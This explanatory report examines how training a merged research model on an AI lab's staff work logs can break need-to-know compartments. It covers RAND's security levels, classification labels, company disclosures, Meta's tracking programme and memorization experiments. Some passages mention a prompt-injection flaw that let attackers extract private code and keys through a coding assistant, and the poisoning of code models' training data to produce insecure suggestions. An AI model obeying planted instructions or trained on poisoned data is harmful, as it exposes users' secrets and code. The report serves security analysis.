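# Training AI research agents on a lab's own work logs, and what it does to need-to-know secrecy

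## Why labs keep research projects apart, and how training can join them

Companies that build advanced AI models keep part of their research secret, some of it even from most of their own staff. They put this restricted information in compartments, each open only to a named list of people or software agents. Access is need-to-know, meaning that the list includes only those whose task requires the information.

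AI researchers now do much of their work through AI agents, and each session leaves a transcript (or log) of the prompts, reasoning, code, tool output and results. These transcripts are useful for training the next research model, and Meta, for example, has set up a programme to collect data on its staff's work. If a lab trains a single model on transcripts from many compartments, the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training and uses to compute every answer) may absorb something from each compartment. Every employee with access to the model can then query it.

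### What the compartments protect

The know-how at stake is called algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research institute RAND, defines these as new techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The definition covers the design of a model's architecture, methods for cleaning training data at scale, methods for improving a model after its main training run, and techniques that make a finished model cheaper to run. It excludes public knowledge, raw datasets and the weights themselves. Excluding the weights is sensible for most purposes, since a weight file and a training method need different safeguards, but it works poorly for a model that has learned training methods from logs, because its weights then contain those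 methods.

Such insights are very valuable. According to the estimate the RAND team uses, algorithmic improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen insight can also stay useful longer than a stolen model, because a thief with enough chips, data and engineers can apply it to each new model.

Insights are also hard to guard. A lab can keep a weight file on a few servers, and its size makes it awkward to smuggle out. An insight may fit in a few sentences, and it turns up in code, design documents, chat messages and people's heads. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that some of the most important insights could leak through an overheard phone call. The RAND team therefore centres its scheme on compartments. An attacker who breaks into one compartment, or recruits one employee, gets only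 the insights in that compartment, and few people have access to all of them.

### The ALPINE and SUMMIT scenario

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels. Each matches a class of attacker and includes the requirements of the levels below it. Level 1 is ordinary cybersecurity without compartments. To show how the other levels differ, the RAND team follows one request through an imaginary company. The company's training-process team has found a recipe that reaches a given capability with far less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen, who works on data curation, wants to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data, because her team must decide which data to prioritise. From level 3 upwards, the codeword for the training-process team's compartment is ALPINE, and the codeword for Dr. Chen's is SUMMIT.

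| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main requirements for compartments | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One skilled person with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it; no formal structure | Her manager asks the training team's lead, who sends a summary |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Documented compartments with codewords, access lists that login systems enforce, separate non-disclosure agreements, tagged files, monitoring of flows between compartments | An ALPINE researcher writes a sanitised summary; it travels through a logged channel and sets off an alert as a first transfer |
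| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state's resources | Separate encryption keys, automatic tagging of files derived from secret ones, few or no shared databases, independent tests of each boundary | Two ALPINE staff approve the summary, which bears a marker unique to its recipient; her own notes inherit its export limits |
| 5 | A thousand experts with years and up to $1 billion | Staff of the top compartments work in one compartment only; separate buildings and suppliers; physical transfers under a two-person rule | She does not know who works in ALPINE; an administrative office passes on her request, and staff hand over the summary on controlled removable media |

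In all four rows, someone entitled to see the recipe reads it, decides how much Dr. Chen's task requires, and writes out only that much. The controls become stricter, from a manager's discretion to an isolated building, but a person always chooses what to share, and training on logs removes that step.

The levels are based on expert judgement. Twenty specialists rated attacks and defences through worksheets, a workshop in May 2025 and interviews, and the RAND team combined their ratings with a scan of the literature. The team did not test the defences. Only one participant had expertise in AI research, while most of the others came from security engineering, security leadership, hardware security or human espionage. That may be why the benchmarks contain detailed rules on phones, windows and travel but very little on training runs.

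### From an ALPINE session to a SUMMIT answer

Suppose a lab has 40 compartments with 15 staff each, 600 people in all, and that ALPINE and SUMMIT are two of these compartments. Each compartment produces 5,000 transcripts a year, between one and two per person per working day. Each transcript is 50,000 tokens long, tokens being the word fragments in which language models process text. The lab's logs for the year contain 200,000 transcripts and 10 billion tokens. ALPINE's training recipe appears in 300 of the transcripts, or about one in 667, because the team uses it all the time. One SUMMIT finding appears in only 4, or one in 50,000, because it was established in a few sessions and nobody had reason to repeat it.

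The lab wants a successor model, a later model trained partly on transcripts that earlier models produced or helped produce. It can get one by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, here the year's logs. It can also use continual training, updating the weights as new transcripts arrive. Either way, if the transcripts come from more than one compartment, the result is a merged model.

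One fact from the recipe, invented like the rest, is that the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) drops to a tenth of its earlier value once the training run has used 70 per cent of the data. The lab operates at RAND's level 3.

The fact first appears in a session where an ALPINE agent reads the recipe to plan an experiment. The company's identity system confirms that the agent is on ALPINE's authorisation list and opens the file, so up to this point the compartment works as designed.

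When the session ends, software saves the transcript to a log store. Level 3 requires tags that record a sensitive file's compartment, so the transcript should carry the ALPINE tag, and only people and agents on ALPINE's list should be able to open it. This restriction works as long as the log store enforces the tags. A company-wide logging service that gathers everything in one searchable place would already break it. Level 4 partly rules out such a service by removing most databases and services that sensitive compartments share.

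Next, a training job reads the transcripts of all 40 compartments. The job runs under its own account, and somebody has to grant that account access to each one separately. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that repeated copying from several compartments into one destination must trigger an alert and a review, and a training job on pooled logs fits that description. But the reviewer has no rule to apply, and if management ordered the training run, the likely outcome is an approved exception.

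The training job then has the model predict each token of the transcripts from the tokens before it, and adjusts the weights, which are a file of numbers, to make the actual token more probable. The ALPINE tag was attached to the transcript, and ordinary training produces no separate part of the weights that corresponds to ALPINE and could carry the tag.

Finally, a SUMMIT employee asks the model when a training run should lower its learning rate. The serving system confirms that she may use the model, which the lab built for all its researchers. It doesn't check ALPINE's list, because the model answers without opening any ALPINE files. If the weights have retained the fact, the answer can contain it. The exchange then enters the log store with a SUMMIT tag, so next year's training job will treat it as SUMMIT's own material.

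An assistant that looked up the recipe in a document store when the employee asked would have been easier to control, because the store could have checked the employee's permissions against the file's tag before releasing anything. A trained model can answer from its weights, without a lookup at which to check permissions. The recipe can leak this way only to the extent that the weights retain it, and whether they retain a fact that appears in 300 transcripts, or in 4, is an empirical question.

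### Where RAND's rules touch on training

RAND's catalogue of 44 attack vectors (ways of obtaining insights without authorisation) includes one that closely resembles this path. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call it "Autocomplete and Code Assistant Leakage" and describe a coding assistant that a company has trained on its full codebase, or that can search the codebase. The assistant's suggestions may reproduce sensitive code for a programmer who has no access to the repository that holds it, because the assistant in effect has broader permissions than any of its users. The leak can happen by accident, but an attacker with access to the internal model could also exploit it, or cause it by tampering with the training data.

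The two examples under that heading support it only in part, because neither shows a model reproducing one team's secrets for another team after training on them. In a 2025 case, a flaw in GitHub Copilot Chat, a coding assistant, let attackers extract source code and access keys from private repositories through planted instructions. This attack did not depend on training. In a 2021 study, researchers slipped crafted files into the training data of code-completion models, which then suggested insecure code.

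The defences include a rule on training that applies from level 2 upward. It is listed with the safeguards for AI models, separately from the compartment rules. Under this rule, labs must not train indiscriminately on highly sensitive insights when outsiders can see the model's outputs. Any training on material that contains insights needs an explicit risk review, and the lab must deploy the resulting model only "within the same security boundary".

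How much this rule forbids depends on what counts as a security boundary. At level 2 there are no formal compartments, so the phrase most naturally means the line between the company and the outside world, and a merged model that only employees can use would comply. At level 4 each compartment has its own encryption keys, so each is arguably a security boundary, and the rule would then bar the merged model outright. The first reading fits the wording better, but the second is possible.

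The compartment rules themselves don't mention training runs, but several rules at the higher levels would hinder one. At level 4, the operating system tags copies, exports and intermediate files made from secret material, and blocks them from unauthorised destinations unless someone logs an exemption. Read literally, this rule covers a weight file trained on ALPINE transcripts. At level 5, the most sensitive compartments exchange data only on approved physical media under the two-person rule, so pooling their logs would take a long series of deliberate decisions. Level 5 also bars staff of those compartments from working in several at once, and a merged model would hold in one file a combination of secrets that none of those employees is allowed to know.

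RAND's level 4 ban on AI coding assistants applies only to those that communicate with outside vendors, so a lab could still use an in-house assistant trained on every repository. RAND also has a separate five-level scale for protecting weights, and a lab may choose different levels on the two scales. RAND acknowledges in a footnote that access to weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them. A merged model's weights are tied much more closely to the innovations behind them, because its training data describe those innovations in words and code, so the weights would need at least as much protection as the most closely guarded insight they contain.

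A lab that followed the whole framework would still have to decide whether a training job may read data from more than one compartment, how to label the finished weights, who may query them, and how to label the answers.

### What label should a merged model carry?

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets rules for classifying US national security information, allows officials to classify a compilation of items that are each unclassified. Under Section 1.7(e), the compilation must reveal an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not already reveal. Section 2.1 requires anyone writing a new document from classified sources to carry over the relevant markings. If there are several sources, the writer must list them and adopt the longest period of secrecy among them. The order does not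 cover a company's commercial secrets, but its reasoning transfers easily to them, and the list of sources for the invented lab's model would include 40 compartments.

In database research, the computer scientist Teresa Lunt separated aggregation from inference in 1989. *NCSC Technical Report*, a study by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, adopts her definition of aggregation, in which someone has explicitly decided to classify a collection above its individual elements. The standard example, also Lunt's, is an intelligence agency's telephone book, which is classified as a whole although each entry is unclassified. In inference, a user deduces secret information from material they are allowed to see. The two often occur together. For example, the agency may classify the book because a reader could work out from it how many people the agency employs,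 or which of them have special skills. The report distinguishes both problems from direct disclosure, in which a system shows a user something forbidden.

All three can occur with a merged model. Direct disclosure occurs if the model reproduces ALPINE's learning-rate rule for a SUMMIT employee. The recipe, SUMMIT's findings and the work of 38 other teams form an aggregate in one set of weights, which may come close to a manual for building the lab's models. The model may also combine facts from its training data to produce a conclusion that no transcript contains. Researchers call this ability out-of-context reasoning.

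The older research offers limited help with these. Ashby and colleagues reported that database designers could control sensitive links between different kinds of data, such as a name and a salary, by labelling the data well. They knew of no effective mechanism for large collections of the same kind of item, such as the telephone book, and some researchers thought policies for such collections were unsound in principle. The research also dealt only with leaks of classified information to people who lacked the required clearance or formal access to its compartments. It excluded informal need-to-know, where a colleague has clearance but no reason to look, which RAND's level 2 depends on.

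For a label that follows mechanically from the inputs, the usual rule is the high-water mark: a product takes the highest label of anything that went into it. Weissman (1969), in *Security Controls In The ADEPT 50 Time Sharing System*, described an early version, in which the computer classified files automatically from the accumulated security history of the files that a job had used. Denning (1976) gave the idea a general mathematical form, a lattice of security classes, in which any two labels have a lowest label that covers both. Write a label as a pair (*s*, *K*), where *s* is the level of sensitivity and *K* the set of compartments. Combining two labels then gives

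(*s*₁, *K*₁) ⊕ (*s*₂, *K*₂) = (max(*s*₁, *s*₂), *K*₁ ∪ *K*₂).

A user may read an item only if the user's clearance is at least as high as the item's classification and includes all of the item's compartments. Commercial systems have applied the same principle. Under the rules in Oracle's *Information Label Adjudication*, when the operating system combines two classifications, it always keeps the higher one.

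Under the formula, the merged model's label combines the highest sensitivity of any transcript with all 40 compartments. Oracle's *Trusted Solaris User's Guide* describes a label of this sort in an operating system. The label, ADMIN_HIGH, is for administrative files and includes every compartment, and only users in roles at that label can read what it covers. Each of the invented lab's 600 staff belongs to only one compartment, so none of them could use the model.

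A lab could object that the high-water mark is too strict, because labels can only rise, and a file that someone writes after opening a secret document may contain nothing from that document. With ordinary documents, a cleared person can read the product and lower its label, as the ALPINE researcher does with Dr. Chen's summary. Nobody can read a weight file that way, so to justify a lower label for the merged model, the lab would need evidence about what the logs contained, how much of it the weights absorbed, and what a user can extract.

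## What research logs contain and which organisations train on them

A lab needs to know what is in the logs before it can decide who may use a merged model. A transcript contains much more than a finished document because it records the whole session, including everything the agent read and every attempt it gave up.

### The parts of a transcript

In an invented session inside ALPINE, the compartment with the training recipe, an employee asks an agent whether the learning rate could drop before the 70 per cent mark without harming the model. The agent opens the recipe, writes a training script and starts six small runs, with the drop at 45, 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70 per cent. The first run crashes because of a mistake in the script, so the agent corrects it and restarts the run. All five early drops give a worse model than the drop at 70 per cent, so the agent advises the employee to leave the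 recipe unchanged.

| Part | In this session | What it can give away |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The employee's question, with a reminder to keep the data mix fixed | What the team is working on, and the 70 per cent figure |
| Retrieved documents | The recipe and last month's results | The full recipe, word for word |
| Reasoning | The agent's notes on why an early drop might do harm | Why the recipe works, which helps a reader adapt it |
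| Code | The training script and its settings | Exact values, in a form that runs |
| Tool output | Error messages and the measured quality of each model | The size of the effect, and names of servers and projects |
| Failed runs | The crash and the five early drops | Which options waste computing power |
| Final result | Advice to keep the drop at 70 per cent | The conclusion, in one line |

A training job uses all seven rows, while a colleague's summary for another team would include only the last row and perhaps a few of the measurements.

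The retrieved documents are the easiest part of a log to control because each comes from a tagged file. Sensitive passages in the reasoning are hard to find and remove because they may paraphrase a secret, for example as "the late drop" or "the usual schedule", without giving a file name. Much of the rest is harmless, including generic code for loading data or drawing charts and the many error messages that come from public software.

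The code, tool output and reasoning from failed runs are valuable because people seldom write up what didn't work, and the log may be the only record of it. Suppose ALPINE tried 25 schedules, at $40,000 a run, before it settled on this one. The 24 rejected schedules cost $960,000. A rival that steals the recipe can use the chosen schedule without knowing about the others, but it will have to adjust the recipe if it has different chips or a larger model. The rejected schedules would then show which changes made results worse and by how much. Failed runs can also mislead, because a run may fail through a bug or because the test model was too small.

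Training on failures gives a successor model practice in finding faults. Finished results don't provide this because they leave out the search that led to the right answers. The ALPINE transcript records a crash, the error message, the agent's diagnosis and the corrected line, in that order, and a model trained on it learns to predict that sequence. The lab therefore has a good reason to keep failures in the training data, even though a rival would want them too.

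### What a model worked out from one company's sessions

Origin's *How Much 'Alpha' Lives in Your AI Traces?* describes a 2026 attempt to measure how much of a company's private know-how such records contain. Origin, which makes software that records AI activity on work computers, ran the test on its own staff's sessions. It defines "alpha" as private knowledge that a company uses repeatedly and that changes what the company does. For example, a rule for deciding which machines get a new release first would count, but the company's use of the programming language Python would not.

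Between 20 June and 19 July, Origin's staff entered about 44,000 eligible prompts in 2,400 sessions. A sampling procedure selected 200 of these sessions, containing about 4,000 prompts, balanced by date, AI provider, user and topic. The experimenter fixed the rules for sampling, extraction and scoring before opening any prompt text.

GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that was no longer at the frontier, then read the sessions in batches. It had no web access, source code or company documents. Its task was to write short claims about how Origin operates, cite the sessions that supported each one, and judge whether each fact was public. It could return no claims. A fresh copy of the model merged duplicate claims without seeing the sessions. Origin separately compared each claim with internal evidence and labelled it correct, partially correct, unsupported or wrong.

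Origin ran the extraction five times on the same 200 sessions and showed the model one more layer of each session every time.

| What the model could see | Claims it made | Claims confirmed as true and private | Accuracy when it called a claim non-public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only (user, provider, number of prompts, topic) | 0 | 0 | – |
| Plus the prompts that staff typed | 12 | 7 | 58% |
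| Plus the assistant's replies | 8 | 6 | 71% |
| Plus tool calls | 9 | 7 | 78% |
| Plus process and file activity on the computer | 12 | 10 | 91% |

The typed prompts alone revealed seven private rules. Adding replies and tool calls did not raise that number, but it made the claims more reliable. Origin's explanation is that prompts record what people intended, including plans they later changed or dropped, while tool calls record what the agent ran and what came back. If that is right, the tool output in a research log not only provides figures but also lets a reader tell the recipe a team uses from the ones it only discussed.

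With just five sessions, the model recovered three private rules from the prompts and five from the full record, including a correct description of how Origin's analytics software estimates the cost of a query. In a follow-up, Origin gave another model a description of one recovered rule, which keeps each machine in the same group as a software release widens from a 10 per cent pilot. This second model had no access to Origin's source code, but the program it wrote passed all four hidden tests and matched the company's real assignments except in one edge case.

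Origin was studying its own work, and it sells a product that records such sessions. It supplied both the sessions and the evidence for grading them, and no outsider repeated the work. The counts are so small that a difference of one claim would change any of the percentages by at least eight points. Origin had no complete list of its private rules to compare the claims with, so the results can't show what share of its know-how the model found.

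The model could also read the sessions while it wrote its claims. The experiment therefore measures what someone could learn by reading the logs, and a model trained on the same logs might retain much less. The rules the model found concerned software releases and confidentiality. An AI lab's research sessions probably reveal more, because the agents in them open the recipes themselves.

### What AI companies disclose

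The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 contains the clearest public statement about training on data from a lab's own staff: the company "may also incorporate data derived from Anthropic employees' use of internal-only model versions".

The word "may" leaves open whether Anthropic did so for this model, and "derived from" could cover anything from full transcripts to ratings of answers. Research sessions with internal models would fit the description, but Anthropic does not mention them or say whether it leaves out sensitive projects. Claude Opus 5 is a public product, so if it was trained on research sessions, customers as well as staff could query the result. RAND's rule against indiscriminate training on sensitive insights is meant for that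 situation.

Anthropic's earlier wording was vaguer. Its published description of the Claude 4 models, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, lists "data we generated internally at Anthropic" among the training sources. The phrase might refer to records of staff sessions, examples written by a model, or both.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists individual users' conversations with ChatGPT and with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, subject to their privacy settings. It also lists synthetic data from earlier OpenAI models and examples of office work that OpenAI commissioned from experienced professionals. It does not mention staff work logs, but it does say that OpenAI and its vendors "create data" to improve its models, a phrase broad enough to include sessions by OpenAI's own researchers.

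The official template has separate entries for public datasets, data from third parties, crawled web pages, user data, synthetic data and other sources. It has none for a company's own work records, and Anthropic put its sentence about employees under user data. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades these summaries from A+ to F, gave Claude Opus 5 a C and GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency, and gave both a D+ for usefulness. The project found 80 summaries and listed 46 more models that appeared to need one but had none. If a summary doesn't mention staff logs, that is therefore weak evidence that the company doesn't train on them. Research models that only employees use are the most likely to learn from research logs, and they may not need a summary at all.

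Anthropic has documented that it may use data from employees' sessions. It is reasonable to infer that a lab has trained one model on research logs from several compartments, because the logs exist and are useful for training, but neither company's summary confirms this.

### Staff as a source of training data

The evidence for other companies comes from journalists and from executives' remarks. Some AI researchers are recording their own work so that future models can learn to do their jobs, according to a column in The Information, a technology news site. The researchers compare this to onboarding a new colleague. They argue that an AI employee would learn best from transcripts or recordings of every meeting the organisation has held and from every decision its people have made on a computer. Such a complete record would include the work of every compartment unless someone excluded parts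 of it.

In May 2026 The Information reported that Microsoft, Meta and xAI, the developer of the Grok models, get AI training data from their employees. According to the report, Microsoft's leaders think the proprietary code that its roughly 100,000 software engineers have written and are still writing can help it build better coding models. A collection of finished code lacks the reasoning and most of the failed attempts found in transcripts, but it still combines the work of many teams, and code was one of the parts of the ALPINE session that revealed exact values.

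SpaceX, xAI's parent company, has a broader plan. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, Elon Musk told staff in a company-wide meeting that Grok would train on "the sum total of all SpaceX information", including data from employees. Taken literally, that includes information restricted to employees who need to know it. Musk did not explain how SpaceX would collect the data, and it was unclear whether employees could refuse. The announcement is not evidence that any Grok model has already been trained on such data.

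### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Meta's programme is the best-documented case, though the data it collected differ from an agent's transcript. Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), a Reuters report based on internal memos, describes software on US-based staff's computers that captures mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and takes occasional snapshots of the screen. Meta wanted its agents to learn everyday computer skills, such as choosing from a dropdown menu. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes a memo by Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, about a future in which agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review it.

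Meta's screen snapshots could capture research secrets, though Meta was not seeking them. The programme started in Meta's AI unit, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), and an employee's screen there could show a training script or a table of results. In April, Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said that the company protected sensitive content and would not use the data in performance reviews, according to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*.

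Employees could not opt out at first. More than 1,800 signed a petition to end the programme, and some worried that it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. On 4 June, HNGN's *Meta Scales Back Plan To Track Employee's Computer Activity* (2026) reported two concessions: a button to pause the recording for 30 minutes and limited opt-outs for staff who handle sensitive work. Hale's *'We have heard your concerns'* (2026) reported the same day that employees could also ask for permanent exclusion, though Hale thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request.

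A half-hour pause is enough for someone who wants to check a bank account, but it does little for a researcher in a compartment like ALPINE, whose work is sensitive all day. It also requires the person to notice that a secret is about to appear. Permanent exclusion fits that researcher better, but it removes the work a research model could learn most from. A lab that applied it strictly to research logs would lose much of their value as training data.

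Meta paused the programme later that month, after one of its engineers discovered that people across the company could open the collected data. According to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project* (2026), the exposed material included private conversations, transcriptions and information about employees' performance. Meta rated the incident SEV 2, on a scale where SEV 0 is the most severe. It said it had no indication that employees had accessed the data improperly, and that it was pausing the programme while it investigated. Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) reported the pause on 22 June.

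The recordings leaked because the data store was open to people who should not have had access. The leak did not require a trained model to reproduce anything. A company-wide logging service in the invented lab would fail in the same way. Meta's leak was in one respect easier to deal with than a leak through weights, because Meta could close access to the store and stop collecting. Those steps would not have changed a model that had already learned from the recordings.

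In September 2026 the programme was still suspended but not cancelled, and Meta indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. Business Standard reported that the company had not explained how it used the data or whether any model trained on it. Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (late October 2026) notes that accounts conflict on whether any model did. It is well established that the data was collected and exposed, but not that it was used for training.

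### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

The US Department of Defense, which has far more experience with compartments than any AI lab, is considering the same step. In March MIT Technology Review (2026) reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments in which AI companies would train military versions of their models on classified data. Commercial models were already answering questions in classified settings, including questions about targets in Iran. Training would go further because it could embed surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the models themselves. A US defence official speaking on background expected it to make models more accurate at certain tasks. The Pentagon did not comment.

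The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* reports that training would take place on a copy of the company's model, in data centres accredited for classified projects. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The Pentagon would first test how well models perform with unclassified material such as commercial satellite images.

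These precautions mostly keep secrets from the AI companies and the public. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* summarises a different problem raised by Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI. If the whole department used one such model, people in one part could get information from another part that they aren't cleared to see. A guarded data centre doesn't prevent this, because these people are authorised to use the model.

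The Pentagon could answer part of Mehta's objection by training a separate model for each level of clearance, but people with the same clearance and different tasks would still share a model. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the AI company Unstructured, gives an example in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, a Fortune article (German, 2026): an analyst who works on Iraq has no business reading reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology. If every analyst's assistant knew all of an agency's secrets, Raymond said, "Compartmentalization goes out the window." A merged model would likewise remove the boundary between ALPINE and SUMMIT.

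Raymond's company and several others sell systems that avoid the problem by keeping secrets out of the weights and having the model look them up in a document store with access checks. In German's example, the Iraq analyst asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf and gets an answer drawn from reports she has clearance to read. If she asks about China, the system has nothing it can retrieve for her.

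The approach is widely used. Ask Sage, one of the companies, has subscriptions from 14,000 teams in 27 US government agencies. The companies' descriptions of the danger are also sales material, but their basic point matches that of Mehta, who was not selling anything similar.

It is not publicly known whether the Pentagon has begun to train models on classified data. In September, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to competitors'. The move does not show that training has started, because a model can run on a classified network without any change to its weights.

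This kind of document store would protect the ALPINE recipe, but an AI lab's successor model would not learn from ALPINE's work. The secure systems that German describes often delete questions and answers when a session ends so that nobody can train on them later, but a lab wants to keep that data. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, called the choice "kind of a Catch-22" because a model that learns enough to do its job also knows too much.

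## How facts in the logs enter a model's weights

A lab that wants its successor model to learn from ALPINE's sessions can train on them in several ways, and the choice affects how much of the recipe ends up in the weights. All of the methods use gradients, which are lists of numbers, one per weight, that show how to adjust the weights to make a given piece of text more probable. Text that produces no gradient of its own can still affect training, because the model uses it to predict the text that does.

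### Four ways to train on a transcript

The simplest method is next-token training on whole transcripts. For a transcript with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training minimises the loss

L = −Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *y*₁ … *y*ᵢ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to each actual token. Every token counts, so the recipe that the agent opened produces gradients in the same way as the agent's own reasoning.

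Supervised fine-tuning of agents normally applies the loss only to tokens that the agent wrote, such as its reasoning, commands and code. A mask, which is a row of ones and zeros alongside the tokens, switches off the rest. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, put both options into one formula:

L(λ) = −[Σ_A log *p*(*y*ᵢ | earlier tokens) + λ Σ_O log *p*(*y*ᵢ | earlier tokens)] / (|A| + λ|O|).

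A is the set of tokens the agent wrote, and O is the set of tokens its tools returned. Setting λ to 0 gives the normal practice, and setting it to 1 counts both kinds equally. The task instructions produce no gradients in either case. Masked tokens stay in the context, so the model can still use them. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, uses a mask so that the model learns how to inspect a database without learning to recite its rows.

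The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that the mask is easy to get wrong. It recommends checking automatically that the mask is as long as the transcript, contains only ones and zeros, and is not all zeros. A mask that accidentally left the whole ALPINE recipe in the loss would pass all three checks.

A lab may also leave tool output in on purpose. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 50,000 terminal sessions, in which about 45 per cent of the tokens were tool output, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. Including tool output in the fine-tuning raised the share of tasks in a terminal benchmark that the smaller model solved at the first attempt from 5.6 to 7.2 per cent. It lowered the larger model's first-attempt score from 12.3 to 11.0 per cent but raised the share of tasks solved within 16 attempts from 23.6 to 27.0 per cent. Including tool output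 needs no extra data or computing power, so a lab that masks it for secrecy may be giving up some performance.

In the third method, another model rewrites the transcripts as new text, such as explanations or questions with answers, and the successor trains on every token of the rewrites. A recipe in the original transcripts therefore produces gradients only through the sentences that restate it.

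The fourth method is reinforcement learning on outcomes. The lab turns a logged task into an exercise, has the model attempt it many times, and scores each attempt. *Selective Rollout* (2026) gives the usual loss for agents:

L = −Adv × Σ_A log *p*(*y*ᵢ | earlier tokens).

Adv, the advantage, is typically the attempt's score compared with the average score for the same task. Only tokens the model wrote during the attempt produce gradients, and Adv scales all of those gradients equally. The old transcript supplies the task and perhaps the files, but the model writes new text.

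### Measuring whether a secret stuck

To find out what a model has retained, auditors often use a canary, an invented secret planted in the training data. Suppose the lab adds an invented project to ALPINE's logs and gives it the code 7316. After training, the auditor shows the model the text that came before the code and ranks all 10,000 four-digit codes by the probability the model assigns to them. The exposure score is

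exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

If 7316 comes 25th, its exposure is 13.29 − 4.64, or about 8.6. First place would give the highest possible score, 13.29. A model that had learned nothing about the code would on average rank it around 5,000, which gives an exposure of 1. Each additional point means the rank has halved. Even a top rank doesn't guarantee that the model will print the code when asked, so auditors measure recovery separately.

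Real secrets are harder to score. The drop in ALPINE's recipe has only about 100 candidates if the auditor considers only whole percentages, which limits exposure to 6.64. A competent model might also rank 70 per cent highly simply because it is a sensible choice, so the auditor would need to compare the result with that of a model that had never seen the logs.

### What the mask leaves in

Even if the mask removes the entire recipe in the ALPINE session from the loss, the agent still writes in its notes that the learning rate drops at 70 per cent, puts 0.70 into the training script, and advises the employee to keep the drop where it is. The tokens in all three produce gradients, because the mask depends on who wrote a token, not on where the information came from.

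How much the weights learn from such a restatement depends heavily on whether the source is still in the model's input. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) fine-tuned a model with 20 billion weights on about 10,000 customer queries to a bank. The queries included 64 canaries, each pairing an invented customer with a four-digit code. The answer always contained the code, and only the answer counted towards the loss. In one version the code also appeared in the query, and in the other the researchers redacted it from the query. They then tested recall with the code hidden.

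Median exposure stayed below 1.2, close to chance, after 64 appearances when the query had contained the code, but reached the maximum by 16 appearances when it had not. The loss function may explain the difference. Training on a token pushes up the model's score for that token with strength 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. A model that can already copy the code from the query may give it a probability of 0.99, which leaves a push of 0.01. Without the code in the query, the probability might be 0.01 and the push 0.99.

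This helps a lab that masks tool output, because a session in which the agent opens the recipe and quotes it may teach the model little about the recipe, even though the quotation produces gradients. The protection is incomplete because agents often convert what they read. For example, the recipe gives the drop as a share of the data, so an agent writing a script for a run of 120,000 steps has to work out the number 84,000. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested such conversions with a model that reads codes from screenshots. After four appearances, exposure stayed near chance for codes that the model could copy directly. Median exposure reached up to 8.76 for codes that it had to unscramble by reversing their order and shifting letters and digits, and codes missing from the screenshot reached the maximum of 14.29.

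The source may also be missing from the model's context during training. To save memory, a lab might cut its 50,000-token transcripts into pieces of 16,000 tokens. If the agent opened the recipe in the first piece and mentioned the 70 per cent figure in the third, the model would have to predict the figure without seeing the recipe, which is the condition under which the canaries were memorised.

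Information that appears only in masked text, and that the agent never restates, seems much safer. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning with masked tool output made their model worse at predicting terminal output. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, report leaks of personal names that appeared in the inputs but not in the training targets, though the effect was small on the strictest count. After fine-tuning on hospital discharge summaries, a one-billion-parameter model completed one name correctly from the preceding text, the same number as before. When the prompt also included the name's first letter, fine-tuning raised correct completions from 25 to 91, but they covered only 15 different names both before and after.

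### How much each method can carry

The four methods differ greatly in how much information they can put into the weights. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an article by the researcher John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that outcome rewards supply only about one bit per attempt.

The argument starts from the update in reinforcement learning, which is the product of two things: the gradient of the attempt's log-probability, and the advantage. The gradient depends on the model and the attempt. Once those are known, only the advantage carries information about what the reward favours. Calculating an update from the advantage cannot add information to it, a rule known as the data processing inequality. In symbols,

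*I*(*G*; *R* | history) ≤ *H*(Adv),

where *G* is the update, *R* the unknown reward function, *I* the information that one gives about the other, and *H* the uncertainty in the advantage. If the only outcomes are success and failure, *H* is at most one bit. By this count, a training run with 10,000 maths problems and 32 attempts at each absorbs at most 320,000 bits.

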